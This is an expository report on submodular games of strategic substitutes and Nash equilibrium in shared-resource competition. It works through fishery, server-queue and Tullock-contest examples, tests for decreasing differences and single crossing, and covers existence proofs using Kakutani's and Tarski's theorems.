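# Submodular Games and Nash Equilibrium in Competition for a Shared Resource

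## The problem of a shared resource and the terms it needs

In a submodular game, which economists also call a game of strategic substitutes, each player wants to do less when the others do more. Competition for a shared resource often has this form. If other boats fish a ground heavily, a day's fishing there brings in less, so a skipper has more reason to spend the day on something else. Drivers choosing a road and firms sending jobs to a server that slows down under load are in much the same position. The usual prediction for such situations is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice.

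The fisheries and water literature calls this kind of resource a common-pool resource. Gardner, Ostrom and Walker, in *The Nature of Common Pool Resource Problems*, define it as a natural or man-made resource so large that keeping people out is costly, though not necessarily impossible. What one person withdraws, such as an acre-foot of water from a groundwater basin, a ton of fish or a barrel of oil, is not fully available to anyone else. They distinguish two problems that users may face, appropriation, which is dividing up what the resource yields now, and provision, which is building the resource, maintaining it, or keeping it from running down.

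The model below covers only appropriation. The condition of the resource is given, and players choose simultaneously in a single round. A fishery that shrinks because last year's catch was too large needs a model in which payoffs change over time.

### A payoff for one user

Suppose each user has an endowment e, which could be money, labour or machine time, and splits it between the shared resource and some outside option. Units that go to the outside option earn a fixed return r apiece. Units that go to the resource earn a return that falls as more people use it. Write x_i for user i's usage, meaning the number of units that user puts into the resource, and X for total usage, the sum over everyone. If the resource returns a − bX per unit, user i's payoff is

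r(e − x_i) + x_i(a − bX).

The resource yields aX − bX² in total, and each user receives a share equal to his or her share of total usage. The payoff therefore uses the average return, a − bX, rather than the return on the last unit of usage.

Roy and Sabarwal (2010), in *Monotone Comparative Statics for Games With Strategic Substitutes*, use this payoff for a fishery with two users, but let r and e differ between them. Experimenters have also paid people to play games with similar payoffs. In the design that Gardner, Ostrom and Walker describe, groups of eight divided tokens between one market with a constant return and another in which the output per token depended on the group's total investment. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2002), in *Appropriating the Commons*, give the numbers for a well-known series of such experiments, in which the resource produces revenue of 23X − 0.25X² and each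 unit of usage costs 5. The cost of 5 has the same effect as a forgone outside return of 5, and for an endowment of 10 they simplify the payoff to 10 + 18x_i − 0.25x_iX.

Rounder numbers are easier to carry around. Let a = 13, b = 1, r = 1 and e = 10. The payoff is then 10 − x_i + x_i(13 − X), which simplifies to

10 + x_i(12 − X).

A user gets the 10 regardless of what anyone does, so it doesn't affect any choice and we can drop it. The remaining payoff, x_i(12 − X), is how much more the user's units earn in the resource than they would have earned outside it. This is the running example.

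### The best response

How much should a user put in? That depends on the others. Let Y_i stand for the usage of everyone except i, so that X = x_i + Y_i. The payoff becomes x_i(12 − Y_i − x_i). For a fixed Y_i below 12, this is an upside-down parabola in x_i. It equals zero at x_i = 0 and again at x_i = 12 − Y_i, and it peaks halfway between, at

x_i = (12 − Y_i)/2.

This is user i's best response, the usage that gives the highest payoff given the others' usage. (In some games several usages tie for the highest payoff, and the best response is a set.) When the others use 12 or more, any positive usage earns less than the outside option, so the best response is zero. The endowment of 10 never limits the best response, which is at most 6.

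Calculus gives the same answer. The derivative of the user's payoff with respect to x_i is 12 − X − x_i. One more unit earns the net return, 12 − X, but lowers the return on each of the x_i units the user already has in the resource, and the user subtracts that loss. Overuse arises because the user does not count the equal loss on each of the Y_i units that other people have in the resource.

| Usage by the others (Y_i) | Best response | Resulting total usage | Net payoff |
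|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

When the others use more, a user cuts back by only half as much. If they add four units, the user's best response falls by two, so total usage still rises by two. With general a, b and r, the best response is (a − r − bY_i)/(2b) wherever it is positive and within the endowment, so an extra unit of Y_i always lowers it by half a unit. The best response under the experimental payoff above has the same slope, although the coefficients are quite different.

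The table has a single column for "the others" because only their total use affects user i. Eight units from one heavy user reduce the return as much as eight units in total from four light users. A game in which the others' choices affect a user only through one number, usually their sum, is called an aggregative game. Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in 1970, and it is very important for proving that an equilibrium exists.

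Many shared resources lack this property. Gardner, Ostrom and Walker point out that farmers near the head of an irrigation canal may get far more water for their effort than farmers at the tail end. A tail-end farmer's payoff depends heavily on which neighbours are drawing water, so it can't be worked out from the sum alone.

### Two users

With two users, Y_1 is x_2 and Y_2 is x_1, so the whole game fits on a graph with user 1's usage on the horizontal axis and user 2's on the vertical axis. User 2's best responses form a straight line that starts at a height of 6, where user 1 puts in nothing, and drops half a unit for each unit to the right, reaching a height of 1 where user 1 puts in all 10. User 1's best responses form the mirror image, a steeper line that starts at 6 on the horizontal axis and rises two units for each unit to the left. The lines cross at one point, where each user puts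 in 4 units.

We can find the equilibrium algebraically by substituting one best response into the other. User 1 chooses (12 − x_2)/2, and x_2 is itself (12 − x_1)/2, so x_1 = 3 + x_1/4. The only solution is x_1 = 4, which gives x_2 = 4. Total usage is 8, and each user nets 4 × (12 − 8) = 16. A user who alone switched to 3 or 5 units would net 15.

A Nash equilibrium is a list of usages in which each is a best response to the rest. The concept comes from John Nash's *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), which allowed players to randomise among their options. Here, unless the text says otherwise, each user in an equilibrium chooses a definite amount. Nash's general existence theorem relies on randomising, so it does not guarantee that an equilibrium in definite amounts exists.

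### Where the terms come from

The term "submodular" comes from the mathematics of optimisation. A function of two quantities is submodular if raising both together adds no more than the sum of what raising each alone would add. *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice* (Topkis, 1978) gave general conditions under which the solution to an optimisation problem rises when a parameter rises, and developed a theory of minimising submodular functions. A lattice is a collection in which any two members have a smallest member above both and a largest member below both. Lists of usages can form a lattice, since any two lists can be combined into a third by taking the larger (or the smaller) entry in every position. The approach is appealing because it works directly with "more" and "less" and can do without derivatives.

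Topkis extended the method to games in 1979 in *Equilibrium Points in Nonzero-Sum n-Person Submodular Games*, but the paper uses "submodular" for the opposite kind of game from those in this report. Its players minimise costs. Minimising a submodular cost is the same as maximising its negative, which is supermodular, meaning that raising both quantities together adds at least as much as raising them separately. Each player therefore has more reason to do more when the others do more. Economists now call such games supermodular, or games of strategic complements. In this report, players maximise payoffs, and a submodular game is one of strategic substitutes.

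The terms "substitutes" and "complements" come from industrial economics. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985) coined "strategic substitutes" and "strategic complements" in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, which studies firms that sell in more than one market. A firm's action in one market can change its costs in another, and so change how its rivals behave there. Whether this helps or hurts the firm depends partly on how more aggressive play, such as a higher quantity or a lower price, affects its rivals' marginal profitability, meaning their gain from playing slightly more aggressively themselves. The products are strategic substitutes if aggressive play lowers that gain and strategic complements if it raises it.

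In the running example, the users' choices are substitutes. Going from 3 units to 4 adds 5 − Y_i to a user's payoff, and that gain shrinks by one for every unit the others add. But sharing a resource does not by itself make usage choices substitutes, because that depends on the payoffs. The 1983 working-paper version of *Multimarket Oligopoly* notes that price competition and quantity competition can each produce either substitutes or complements. Firms' quantity choices are the textbook case of substitutes, yet they can become complements when demand has constant elasticity, meaning that a one per cent change in price always changes demand by the same percentage.

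### What "well-behaved" could mean

Someone who has written down a model like this one will want to know whether the game is well-behaved. The word could mean at least four things:

- An equilibrium exists.
- There is only one.
- Users who start somewhere else, and keep adjusting to one another, end up there.
- When a tax, a shock or a new user changes the game, the equilibrium moves in a direction that one can work out in advance.

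Games of strategic complements provide much of this with little extra work. The survey *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024) includes Topkis's result that the equilibria of a supermodular game have a largest and a smallest member. There may be others in between, but an analyst can at least bracket them and follow the two extremes as conditions change.

Games of strategic substitutes have no such bracket. Roy and Sabarwal explain that when such a game has several equilibria, no two are comparable, so a move from one to another that raises one player's usage must lower another's. In general, decreasing best responses alone guarantee none of the four properties.

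An equilibrium can fail to exist even with only three users. Suppose they sit in a ring, and each wants one unit if the neighbour on the left takes none, and none if that neighbour takes one. Every best response is decreasing, but an equilibrium would require ones and zeros to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three users. Roy and Sabarwal acknowledge this gap in their theory. They treat decreasing best responses as part of the definition of a game of strategic substitutes, and add continuity and related conditions separately to ensure that an equilibrium exists.

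An example from Gardner, Ostrom and Walker shows that a game can have more than one equilibrium, and that users who keep adjusting to each other may never reach one. Two users choose between two fishing spots, and split the catch if they pick the same one. Suppose the better spot is worth 10 and the other 6. Each user earns more at the spot the other has not chosen, getting 10 rather than 3 if that is the better spot and 6 rather than 5 if it is the worse one. Without randomising, there are therefore two equilibria, one for each way of assigning the spots, and the payoffs don't favour either. If both users start at the better spot and move at the same time, they meet at the worse one, get 3 each, and both go back. They never settle if they keep reacting like this. Gardner, Ostrom and Walker doubt that either assignment would emerge under open access, and think it much more likely that the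 users would randomise.

Subsidising two firms can lower the output of one of them, even when the equilibrium exists and is unique. In Roy and Sabarwal's example, two firms share a subsidy, and a firm that receives less than a third of it produces less than before, because the effect of its rival's expansion outweighs the effect of its own share.

The two-user running example has all four properties. That makes it good for learning the definitions and a little too reassuring about everything else.

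An equilibrium need not be efficient. If both users in the example put in only 3 units, each would net 18 instead of the 16 they get at equilibrium. But the best response to a user who puts in 3 is 4.5, so this better arrangement is not an equilibrium.

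## Testing whether usage choices are strategic substitutes

In the running example, we could solve for the best response and see that it falls as the others use more. Most payoff functions are harder to solve, and some best responses have no formula. We can instead test the payoff function directly, usually in a line or two.

### Decreasing differences

The test concerns one user at a time, so we can drop the subscript i for now. Write u(x, Y) for the payoff from usage x when the others use Y in total. Pick a lower usage x and a higher usage x′. The gain from using more is the payoff from x′ minus the payoff from x. A payoff function has decreasing differences if this gain never grows as the others use more. In symbols, whenever x < x′ and Y < Y′,

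u(x′, Y′) − u(x, Y′) ≤ u(x′, Y) − u(x, Y).

If the inequality is always strict, the differences are strictly decreasing.

In the running example, a user who goes from x to x′ gains (x′ − x)(12 − x − x′ − Y). Going from 2 units to 5 raises the user's payoff by 15 when the others use nothing and by 3 when they use 4 units, but lowers it by 9 when they use 8. Each extra unit of Y lowers the gain by x′ − x, so the differences are strictly decreasing.

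The condition concerns a user's gain from using more, not whether other users cause harm. Suppose other people's boats take none of a user's fish but make noise that costs the user one unit of payoff for each unit of the others' usage. The user's payoff might then be x(12 − x) − Y. Each additional boat makes the user worse off, but the user's best response is always 6, because the noise costs the same however much the user fishes.

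A smooth payoff function has decreasing differences exactly when its cross-derivative, ∂²u/∂x∂Y, is never positive. The cross-derivative is the rate at which the user's marginal payoff, ∂u/∂x, changes as the others' usage, Y, rises. The gain from moving from x to x′ is the integral of the marginal payoff between them, so if the marginal payoff never rises with Y, neither does the gain. Conversely, if the gain never rises with Y even when x′ is very close to x, neither does the marginal payoff. In the running example, the marginal payoff is 12 − Y − 2x and the cross-derivative is −1 everywhere.

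If the others' choices matter separately and not just through their sum, as on an irrigation canal, ∂²u_i/∂x_i∂x_j must be at most zero for every other user j. This also covers the case where several of them increase their usage together, because we can treat the increases as happening one after another, and user i's gain from using more falls or stays the same at each step.

### Why best responses fall

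Suppose the differences are strictly decreasing and the others' usage rises from Y to Y′. Let x be a best response to Y and x′ a best response to Y′. To prove that x′ is no higher than x, suppose for contradiction that x′ is higher.

1. Since x′ is a best response to Y′, it does at least as well as x there. The gain from x to x′ is therefore at least zero when the others use Y′.
2. Since differences are strictly decreasing, the same gain is larger when the others use only Y. There it must be above zero.
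3. So x′ does strictly better than x against Y. But x is a best response to Y, which is a contradiction.

If the higher usage is worth choosing when the resource is crowded, it is an even better choice when the resource is less crowded, so the user would have chosen it then too.

The proof uses no derivatives and doesn't require the payoff to be continuous or have a single peak, so it also works when usage comes in whole boats. In the running example with whole units, the best response is 6 when Y is 0. When Y is 1, 5 and 6 tie with a payoff of 30 each. When Y is 2, the best response is 5, and when Y is 3, 4 and 5 tie. However the user breaks the ties, the choice never goes up as Y rises, although it can stay the same.

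The proof requires both x and x′ to be possible choices in both situations. A capacity limit that tightens as the others use more meets this requirement. If x′ fits under the tighter limit, it also fits under the looser one, and x fits under both because it is smaller than x′. The proof could fail under a rule that allowed each user more when the others used more.

If the differences are only weakly decreasing, Step 2 implies that the gain against Y is at least zero. It can't be above zero, because x is a best response to Y, so it is exactly zero. The gain against Y′ lies between zero and the gain against Y, so it is also zero. A user may therefore move up from x to x′ as the others use more, but only when the two usages give the same payoff against both Y and Y′. The largest and smallest best responses still never rise.

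Whether differences are strictly or weakly decreasing doesn't matter for most purposes, but it does for an existence theorem for aggregative games covered in *Strategic complementarity in games*. The theorem requires best responses to be "strongly decreasing", meaning that they fall however the user breaks ties. Decreasing differences guarantee this only if they are strict.

### A weaker condition

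The proof depends only on the sign of the gain from using more. This suggests a weaker condition, which Roy and Sabarwal call the decreasing single-crossing property. If the higher usage is no better than the lower one when the others use little, it must still be no better when they use more, and if it is strictly worse, it must remain strictly worse. So as Y rises, the gain can go from positive to negative, but never back.

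A more realistic version of the running example shows why one might want this weaker condition. The resource returns 13 − X per unit, before subtracting the outside return of 1, so the return is negative once X passes 13. Suppose that it stops at zero instead. Going from 3 units to 4 then lowers a user's payoff by 4 when the others use 9, but only by 1 when they use 10, because the return is already zero and the user loses only the outside return on the extra unit. The gain rises from −4 to −1, so decreasing differences fail. But the gain stays negative when the others use even more. Decreasing single crossing still holds, and best responses still fall.

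The condition is ordinal, so rescaling payoffs without changing how the user ranks the options does not affect it. It derives from *Monotone Comparative Statics* (Milgrom and Shannon, 1994), which gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the best choices in an optimisation problem to move in one direction with a parameter. Roy and Sabarwal adapted the proof to choices that fall. When a user chooses a single number, decreasing single crossing is necessary and sufficient for best responses to fall, in the weak sense that allows for ties, for every set of options the user might have.

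A failure of the test does not prove that the best response rises in the actual game, because the test concerns every set of options. Suppose the condition fails because the lower of two usages is at least as good against light use, while the higher is strictly better against heavy use. A user with only those two options could choose the lower against light use and would switch to the higher against heavy use. With the full range of options, a third usage may beat both, and the best response may still fall.

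Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on: "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, show that much weaker conditions are enough to compare just two situations, such as the same decision maker under two regimes. An analyst therefore has less to check to show that a user will cut back when a particular new fleet arrives than to show that the user's best response falls everywhere.

*Strategic complementarity in games* points out that ordinal conditions have no equivalent in terms of derivatives and may no longer hold when two payoff functions are added together. If a user's payoff is the sum of earnings from a catch and a payment from a co-operative, the total has decreasing differences whenever both parts do, but it may fail single crossing even if both parts satisfy it. It therefore makes sense to try the cross-derivative first and turn to the ordinal condition if that fails.

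### Choices with several dimensions

A skipper may choose how many days to spend on each of two fishing grounds. Each choice is then a pair of numbers, and two pairs cannot always be ranked, since one may have more days on the first ground and fewer on the second. Decreasing differences alone no longer guarantee that best responses fall.

Suppose the skipper's payoff is

x_1(12 − x_1 − Y_1) + x_2(12 − x_2 − Y_2) − x_1x_2,

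where the subscripts now stand for grounds, and the last term reflects a crew that gets more tired on each ground the more it works on the other. If nobody else is fishing, the best choice is 4 days on each ground. If others then put 3 days into the first ground, the best choice becomes 2 days there and 5 on the second. The skipper has cut back on the crowded ground but moved some of the effort across.

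To rule this out, the payoff must also be supermodular in the user's own choice, so that raising both of the user's usages together adds at least as much to the payoff as the two separate increases combined. With smooth payoffs, this means ∂²u/∂x_1∂x_2 must be at least zero. If the last term in the example becomes +x_1x_2, as if work on one ground made work on the other easier, and others add the same 3 days on the first ground, the user's best choice falls from 12 days on each ground to 10 on the first and 11 on the second.

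Let x be a best list against light use by the others and x′ a best list against heavy use. Taking the larger entry in each position gives a third list, and taking the smaller gives a fourth. Both new lists are possible choices because the set of possible lists is a lattice under these two operations.

1. Against heavy use, x′ does at least as well as the list of smaller entries.
2. If x′ is higher than that list in some position, strictly decreasing differences imply that x′ does strictly better than it against light use.
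3. Going from x to the list of larger entries makes the same increases from a higher starting point. By supermodularity it gains at least as much, so it also makes the user strictly better off against light use.

Since x was already best against light use, step 3 is impossible. So x′ must be the list of smaller entries, and is no higher than x in any position.

According to Amir and Rietzke, the theory relies on only two conditions, one between each decision and the parameter and another between the components of the decision. These conditions run in opposite directions in a game of strategic substitutes, where payoffs have decreasing differences between a user's choice and the others' choices but are supermodular within the user's own choice. When the choice is a single number, the second condition holds automatically because any two choices can be ordered.

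### The slope of the best response

Decreasing differences settle the direction in which a best response moves. Its slope shows by how much a user cuts back, and for smooth payoffs there is a formula. At a best response strictly between the lowest and highest possible usage, the marginal payoff ∂u/∂x is zero. It has to stay at zero as Y changes and the user adjusts. One more unit of Y changes the marginal payoff directly by ∂²u/∂x∂Y, and the user's adjustment changes it by ∂²u/∂x² times the slope. The two effects must cancel, so

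slope = −(∂²u/∂x∂Y) / (∂²u/∂x²).

The denominator is negative if the payoff curves downward at its peak, so the slope has the same sign as the cross-derivative. In the running example, the cross-derivative is −1 and the own second derivative is −2, so the slope is −1/2. The formula doesn't apply where the best response is stuck at zero, as it is in the example once Y reaches 12. The slope beyond that point is zero.

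### Payoffs built on an average return

Many models of a shared resource have a payoff of the form

x_i A(X) − c_i(x_i),

where A(X) is the average return per unit of usage and c_i is user i's own cost. The running example has A(X) = 12 − X and no further cost. The marginal payoff is A(X) + x_i A′(X) − c_i′(x_i), and differentiating it with respect to the others' usage gives the condition for decreasing differences:

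A′(X) + x_i A″(X) ≤ 0.

The cost has dropped out because it depends only on the user's own usage. So a user's costs don't affect whether that user's choice is a strategic substitute for the others' choices.

When the others add a unit, the user's next unit earns less, and A′ measures this effect. The others' extra unit may also change how much the user's next unit lowers the return on the x_i units the user already has, and x_i A″ measures this change. If the average return falls in a straight line, or falls faster as usage rises, neither effect is positive and the game passes the test. If the return levels off as usage rises, A″ is positive and the two effects have opposite signs, so the result depends on how large x_i is.

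For a given X, the left-hand side is linear in x_i, so it is enough to check x_i = 0 and x_i = X. Every user passes the test if A′(X) and A′(X) + X A″(X) are both at most zero.

In a queue, the return per job falls faster and faster as more jobs arrive. *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation* (Kishor and Niyogi, 2026) uses a standard queueing model in which a job's average response time is 1/(μ − X), where μ is the rate at which the server can process jobs and X is the rate at which they arrive. Suppose a server can process 9 jobs a second, each completed job is worth as much to its user as avoiding one second of waiting, and users choose how many jobs to send per second. The return per job is then A(X) = 1 − 1/(9 − X), which bends downward, so usage choices are strategic substitutes. If the others send Y jobs a second, a user's best response is (9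 − Y) − √(9 − Y), which is 6 when the others send nothing, 2 when they send 5 and 0 when they send 8.

Costs do affect the slope, which in this family of models is

−(A′ + x_i A″) / (2A′ + x_i A″ − c_i″).

In the server example, the slope is −5/6 when the others send nothing, so a user there cuts back much more in response to newcomers than a user in the running example. A cost that rises more and more steeply weakens this response. Adding a cost of x_i² to the running example, for instance, changes the slope from −1/2 to −1/4. For any user who passes the test, the slope stays above −1 as long as A′ is less than c_i″, and this limit matters for uniqueness.

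### A contest for a fixed prize

A fishery's total catch could be worth 100 however many boats go out, with users sharing it in proportion to effort and each unit of effort costing 1. User i's payoff is then 100x_i/X − x_i, where x_i is that user's effort and X is total effort, so the average return per unit of effort is 100/X. Economists call this a Tullock contest and also use it to model lobbying and various kinds of races.

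The average return levels off sharply as X rises, and A′ + x_i A″ equals 100(x_i − Y_i)/X³. This is at most zero only when user i puts in no more effort than all the others combined, so a user who accounts for more than half of total effort fails the test.

The marginal payoff is zero at the best response, so 100Y_i/X² = 1. Total effort X is then 10√Y_i, and the best response is 10√Y_i − Y_i for Y_i between 0 and 100.

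| Effort by the others (Y_i) | Best response | User's share of total effort | Slope | Gain from choosing 25 instead of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 1.5 | −2.8 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 0 | 2.0 |
| 64 | 16 | 20% | −0.375 | −0.9 |

The best response rises until the others' effort reaches 25 and falls after that. Against an effort of 4, a user who puts in 16 already has 80 per cent of the prize, so there isn't much left to win. If the others increase their effort to 25, that user's share drops to 39 per cent and an extra unit of effort wins about 1.5, which is more than it costs, so the user raises their effort. Once the others put in 64, that increase is no longer worthwhile. The last column also rules out the ordinal condition, because the gain from raising effort from 16 to 25 goes from negative to positive and back to negative.

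When nobody else makes any effort, the user has no best response, because any positive effort, however small, wins the whole prize, and half that effort would win it too. *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2024) deals with this by assuming that the user then makes a small fixed effort.

A contest may still behave like a game of strategic substitutes near equilibrium. If three identical users put in equal effort, each accounts for a third of the total, well under half, so each would cut back if the others did slightly more. *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (2019) cites a 2018 result by Hinnosaar that Tullock contests with at least three players meet a stronger version of strategic substitutes near equilibrium. With two identical users, the equilibrium is at 25 each, the point where the best response stops rising and starts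 to fall. An analyst who can show that the others' total effort never falls below 25 can treat the best response as decreasing, but a theorem that requires it to decrease everywhere doesn't apply to the contest as a whole.

The same problem can arise for a dominant firm when demand has constant elasticity. If the average return is proportional to X raised to the power −k, a user passes the test as long as their share of total usage is at most 1/(1 + k). In the contest, k = 1, so the limit is one half. If the return falls more slowly, with k = 1/2, the limit rises to two thirds.

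### Splitting a fixed load

In Kishor and Niyogi's own model, each user has a fixed load of jobs and chooses only how to split it over several servers. The test for strategic substitutes fails here before payoffs are considered, although the model looks like an ordinary shared-resource problem and extra traffic does make a server less attractive.

A user has 6 jobs a second to split between two servers that can each process 9. If nobody else is using the servers, the best split is 3 and 3. If other users send 5 jobs a second to the first server, the best split changes. Under Kishor and Niyogi's formula, the user leaves spare capacity on each server in proportion to the square root of the capacity the others have left there, so the user sends 1.2 jobs a second to the first server and 4.8 to the second.

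Taking the larger entry in each position of these two splits gives 3 and 4.8, a total of 7.8. Taking the smaller entries gives 1.2 and 3, a total of 4.2. Neither is a way of splitting 6 jobs, so the set of possible splits is not a lattice in the usual order. No two different splits can be compared in this order, because more on one server always means less on another. It makes no sense to ask whether the user's usage as a whole goes down, since the total is fixed.

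Letting the user hold some jobs back wouldn't help. The user could send all 6 to the first server or all 6 to the second, but the list of larger entries from those two choices would total 12.

With exactly two servers and a fixed load for each user, choices are strategic substitutes in the number of jobs a user sends to the first server, which determines the whole split. When the others move jobs from the second server to the first, the first becomes slower and the second faster, and both changes give the user a reason to send fewer jobs to the first. With three or more servers, the usual order gives no similar way to show this. Kishor and Niyogi don't need one, since they use the convexity of response times to prove that each user has a unique best response, and that users with equal loads have a unique equilibrium in which they all split their jobs in the same way.

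### Other meanings of "submodular game"

Anyone who searches for "submodular game" will find results about games quite unlike the payoff-maximising games of strategic substitutes in this report.

Some authors apply "submodular" to costs, as Topkis did. In *Nonzero-Sum Submodular Monotone-Follower Games*, Dianetti and Ferrari (2019) study players who make choices over time under uncertainty and minimise submodular costs. Dianetti and Ferrari assume "decreasing differences", but of costs, so the players' choices are strategic complements. Best responses therefore preserve order, which lets them use Tarski's fixed-point theorem. The theorem guarantees a fixed point for any order-preserving map from a complete lattice to itself. (In a complete lattice, every collection of members, not just every pair, has a smallest member above it and a largest member below it.) They also show that players who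 start from zero and repeatedly switch to their best responses converge to an equilibrium. Neither argument works for the running example, where best responses reverse order. Written as a cost, the example's payoff is −x_i(12 − X), which has a cross-derivative of +1 and is therefore supermodular. The quickest way to tell which convention a paper uses is to check whether its players maximise or minimise.

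In computer science and engineering, "submodular" often describes a function of sets. Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, define such a function by diminishing returns, meaning that adding an item to a set increases the value at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the first. The area covered by a group of sensors is an example, because a new sensor's coverage overlaps more with that of many existing sensors than with that of a few.

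A game can then be called submodular because of the designer's objective, whatever the players' payoffs look like. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, consider a designer who wants a team of agents to choose resources well and who decides what payoff each agent will pursue. They call these games "submodular games" when the designer's objective is submodular. Suppose that a resource is worth 10 if at least one agent covers it, and that further agents add nothing. The designer could give each agent a payoff equal to its marginal contribution, which is 10 for an agent alone and 0 for each of two agents together, or split the value equally, so that two agents get 5 each. Under both rules, an agent has less reason to choose the resource when another agent is there. But Singh and Brown also consider a rule for agents who can't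 observe one another, under which each agent pursues the full 10 regardless of what the others do. The objective is still submodular, but the agents' choices no longer affect one another's payoffs.

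## Proving existence with smooth payoffs, two users or two groups

The most widely used existence theorem for games like these does not require strategic substitutes. MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.122 Problem Set #3* sets its proof as an exercise and names it after the mathematicians Gérard Debreu, Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg. A game with finitely many users has an equilibrium in definite amounts if it meets three conditions:

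- Each user's set of possible usages is compact and convex. When usage is a single number, this means an interval that includes both its endpoints.
- Each user's payoff is continuous, so that a small change in anyone's usage never makes it jump.
- Each user's payoff is quasi-concave in that user's own usage. The usages that earn at least some given amount must form an interval without gaps, whatever the amount. Concave payoffs have this property, and so does any payoff that rises to a single peak and then falls.

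The running example meets all three conditions, since usage can be anything from 0 to 10 and the payoff is a parabola in x_i. So we know, without solving for it, that an equilibrium exists for any number of users, even if their outside returns differ.

Weibull (2015), in *Lecture 2*, gives the proof in a few steps:

1. A user has at least one best response to anything the others do, because a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum.
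2. A user's best responses to given usage by the others form an interval. If two usages tie for best, quasi-concavity implies that everything between them is just as good.
3. Best responses survive limits. If the others' usage approaches some level, and the user's best responses along the way approach some usage, then by continuity that usage is a best response to that level.
4. Match each list of usages with the set of all lists made up of best responses to it. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that, given steps 1 to 3, at least one list belongs to its own set. In that list, every user's choice is a best response to the rest.

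If every best response is unique, Brouwer's older theorem is enough for step 4. It guarantees that a continuous map from a compact convex set to itself maps at least one point to itself. In one dimension, this means that a continuous curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge must meet the diagonal.

Nash applied Kakutani's theorem to players who randomise. Probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so the choice sets are convex even when the underlying options are not. Each player's expected payoff is also linear in that player's own probabilities. Randomising therefore provides the conditions that the theorem above has to assume.

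### When continuity and concavity are enough

For payoffs built on an average return, x_i A(X) − c_i(x_i), the payoff is concave in own usage if

2A′(X) + x_i A″(X) − c_i″(x_i) ≤ 0.

The test for strategic substitutes was A′(X) + x_i A″(X) ≤ 0. If a user passes that test, the average return never rises with total usage, and the user's cost is convex (each further unit costs at least as much as the last), then the user's payoff is also concave in their own usage. This is because the payoff's second derivative is the left-hand side of the test plus A′ and −c_i″, both of which are at most zero. An analyst who has already shown strategic substitutes in this family, with divisible usage and continuous payoffs, therefore only has to check that the cost function is convex.

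The theorem also covers games that fail the test for substitutes. Suppose one user splits 6 jobs a second between two servers and a second user splits 2. Each user's set of possible splits is not a lattice in the usual order, but it is compact and convex. If each server can process 9 jobs a second, neither can be overloaded, so waiting times are continuous. Each user's total waiting time is also convex in that user's split, so an equilibrium exists.

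The theorem requires only quasi-concavity, which is weaker than concavity. When the resource's return stops at zero instead of turning negative, a user's payoff falls steeply until the return reaches zero and then more gently, so it is not concave. The theorem still applies because the payoff has only one peak and is therefore quasi-concave.

Compactness usually isn't an obstacle either. In a market where firms may produce any quantity, Weibull assumes that for each firm there is an output so high that the firm would lose money producing it, whatever the others did. Ignoring outputs above that level leaves a bounded interval. If prices and costs are continuous, the only condition left to assume is quasi-concavity.

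One user's options may even depend on what the others choose, as they do under a shared quota. Rosen's *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965) proves that concave games with such constraints have an equilibrium. Suppose a regulator limits total usage in the two-user running example to 6, so each user can take at most what the other leaves. Every division of the 6 units is then an equilibrium, including 3 each and 6 for one user, because neither user wants to cut back and the limit prevents either from taking more. The equilibrium therefore need not be unique, and Rosen needed a stronger condition to prove uniqueness.

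### Fixed costs and indivisible units

Suppose each user in the running example must buy a licence for 25 before using the resource. The payoff is then x_i(12 − X) − 25 for any positive usage and 0 for none. This jump at zero makes the payoff discontinuous, and the payoff is no longer quasi-concave either. If the others use 2 units, a user's best positive choice is 5, which earns 5 × 5 = 25, exactly the price of the licence. Using 5 units or none therefore gives a payoff of 0, while using 3 gives −4. Step 2 of the proof fails because 0 and 5 are both best responses but nothing between them is.

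The user's best response falls from 6 to 5 as the others' usage rises from 0 to 2, and then drops to 0. With two users, 4 units each is no longer an equilibrium, because each would lose 9. No other equal usage is an equilibrium either. If both use 2 or less, each would rather use at least 5, and if both use more than 2, each would rather use none. There may still be an equilibrium with unequal usage, but we can't determine that from the theorem.

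A continuous payoff can also fail to be quasi-concave, for instance if a user's cost per unit drops sharply at a large scale. In a contest for a fixed prize, each user's payoff is concave whenever somebody else makes an effort, but it is not continuous, because it jumps when total effort falls to zero. Two identical users still have an equilibrium at an effort of 25 each, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for an equilibrium to exist.

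Existence is harder to prove when units are indivisible, because a set of whole numbers has gaps and so is not convex. Luckraz (2026), in *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games*, explains that Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems do not apply directly to a finite set of options. A proof has to let players randomise, as Nash did, or find some other structure, such as an order. In the two-user running example, using 4 units each is still an equilibrium when usage is restricted to whole units, and ties between best responses add two more, in which one user uses 5 units and the other 3.

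### Tarski's theorem and decreasing maps

*A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications* (Tarski, 1955) proves that every increasing map f from a complete lattice to itself has a fixed point, meaning an x with f(x) = x. The theorem requires neither continuity nor convexity. The fixed points themselves form a complete lattice, so there is a largest and a smallest one.

For the proof, let u be the smallest member of the lattice that is at or above every point x with x ≤ f(x).

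1. For any such x, x ≤ u. Since f is increasing, f(x) ≤ f(u), and therefore x ≤ f(u).
2. So f(u) is also at or above all these points. Since u is the smallest member that is, u ≤ f(u).
3. Applying f to both sides gives f(u) ≤ f(f(u)). So f(u) is itself one of the points we started with, and f(u) ≤ u.

Steps 2 and 3 give f(u) = u. To apply this to a game of strategic complements, let f map each list of usages to the list of users' largest best responses. This map is increasing, so the game has an equilibrium. The argument still works when users must choose whole numbers of boats or pay licence fees, as long as every user always has a largest best response.

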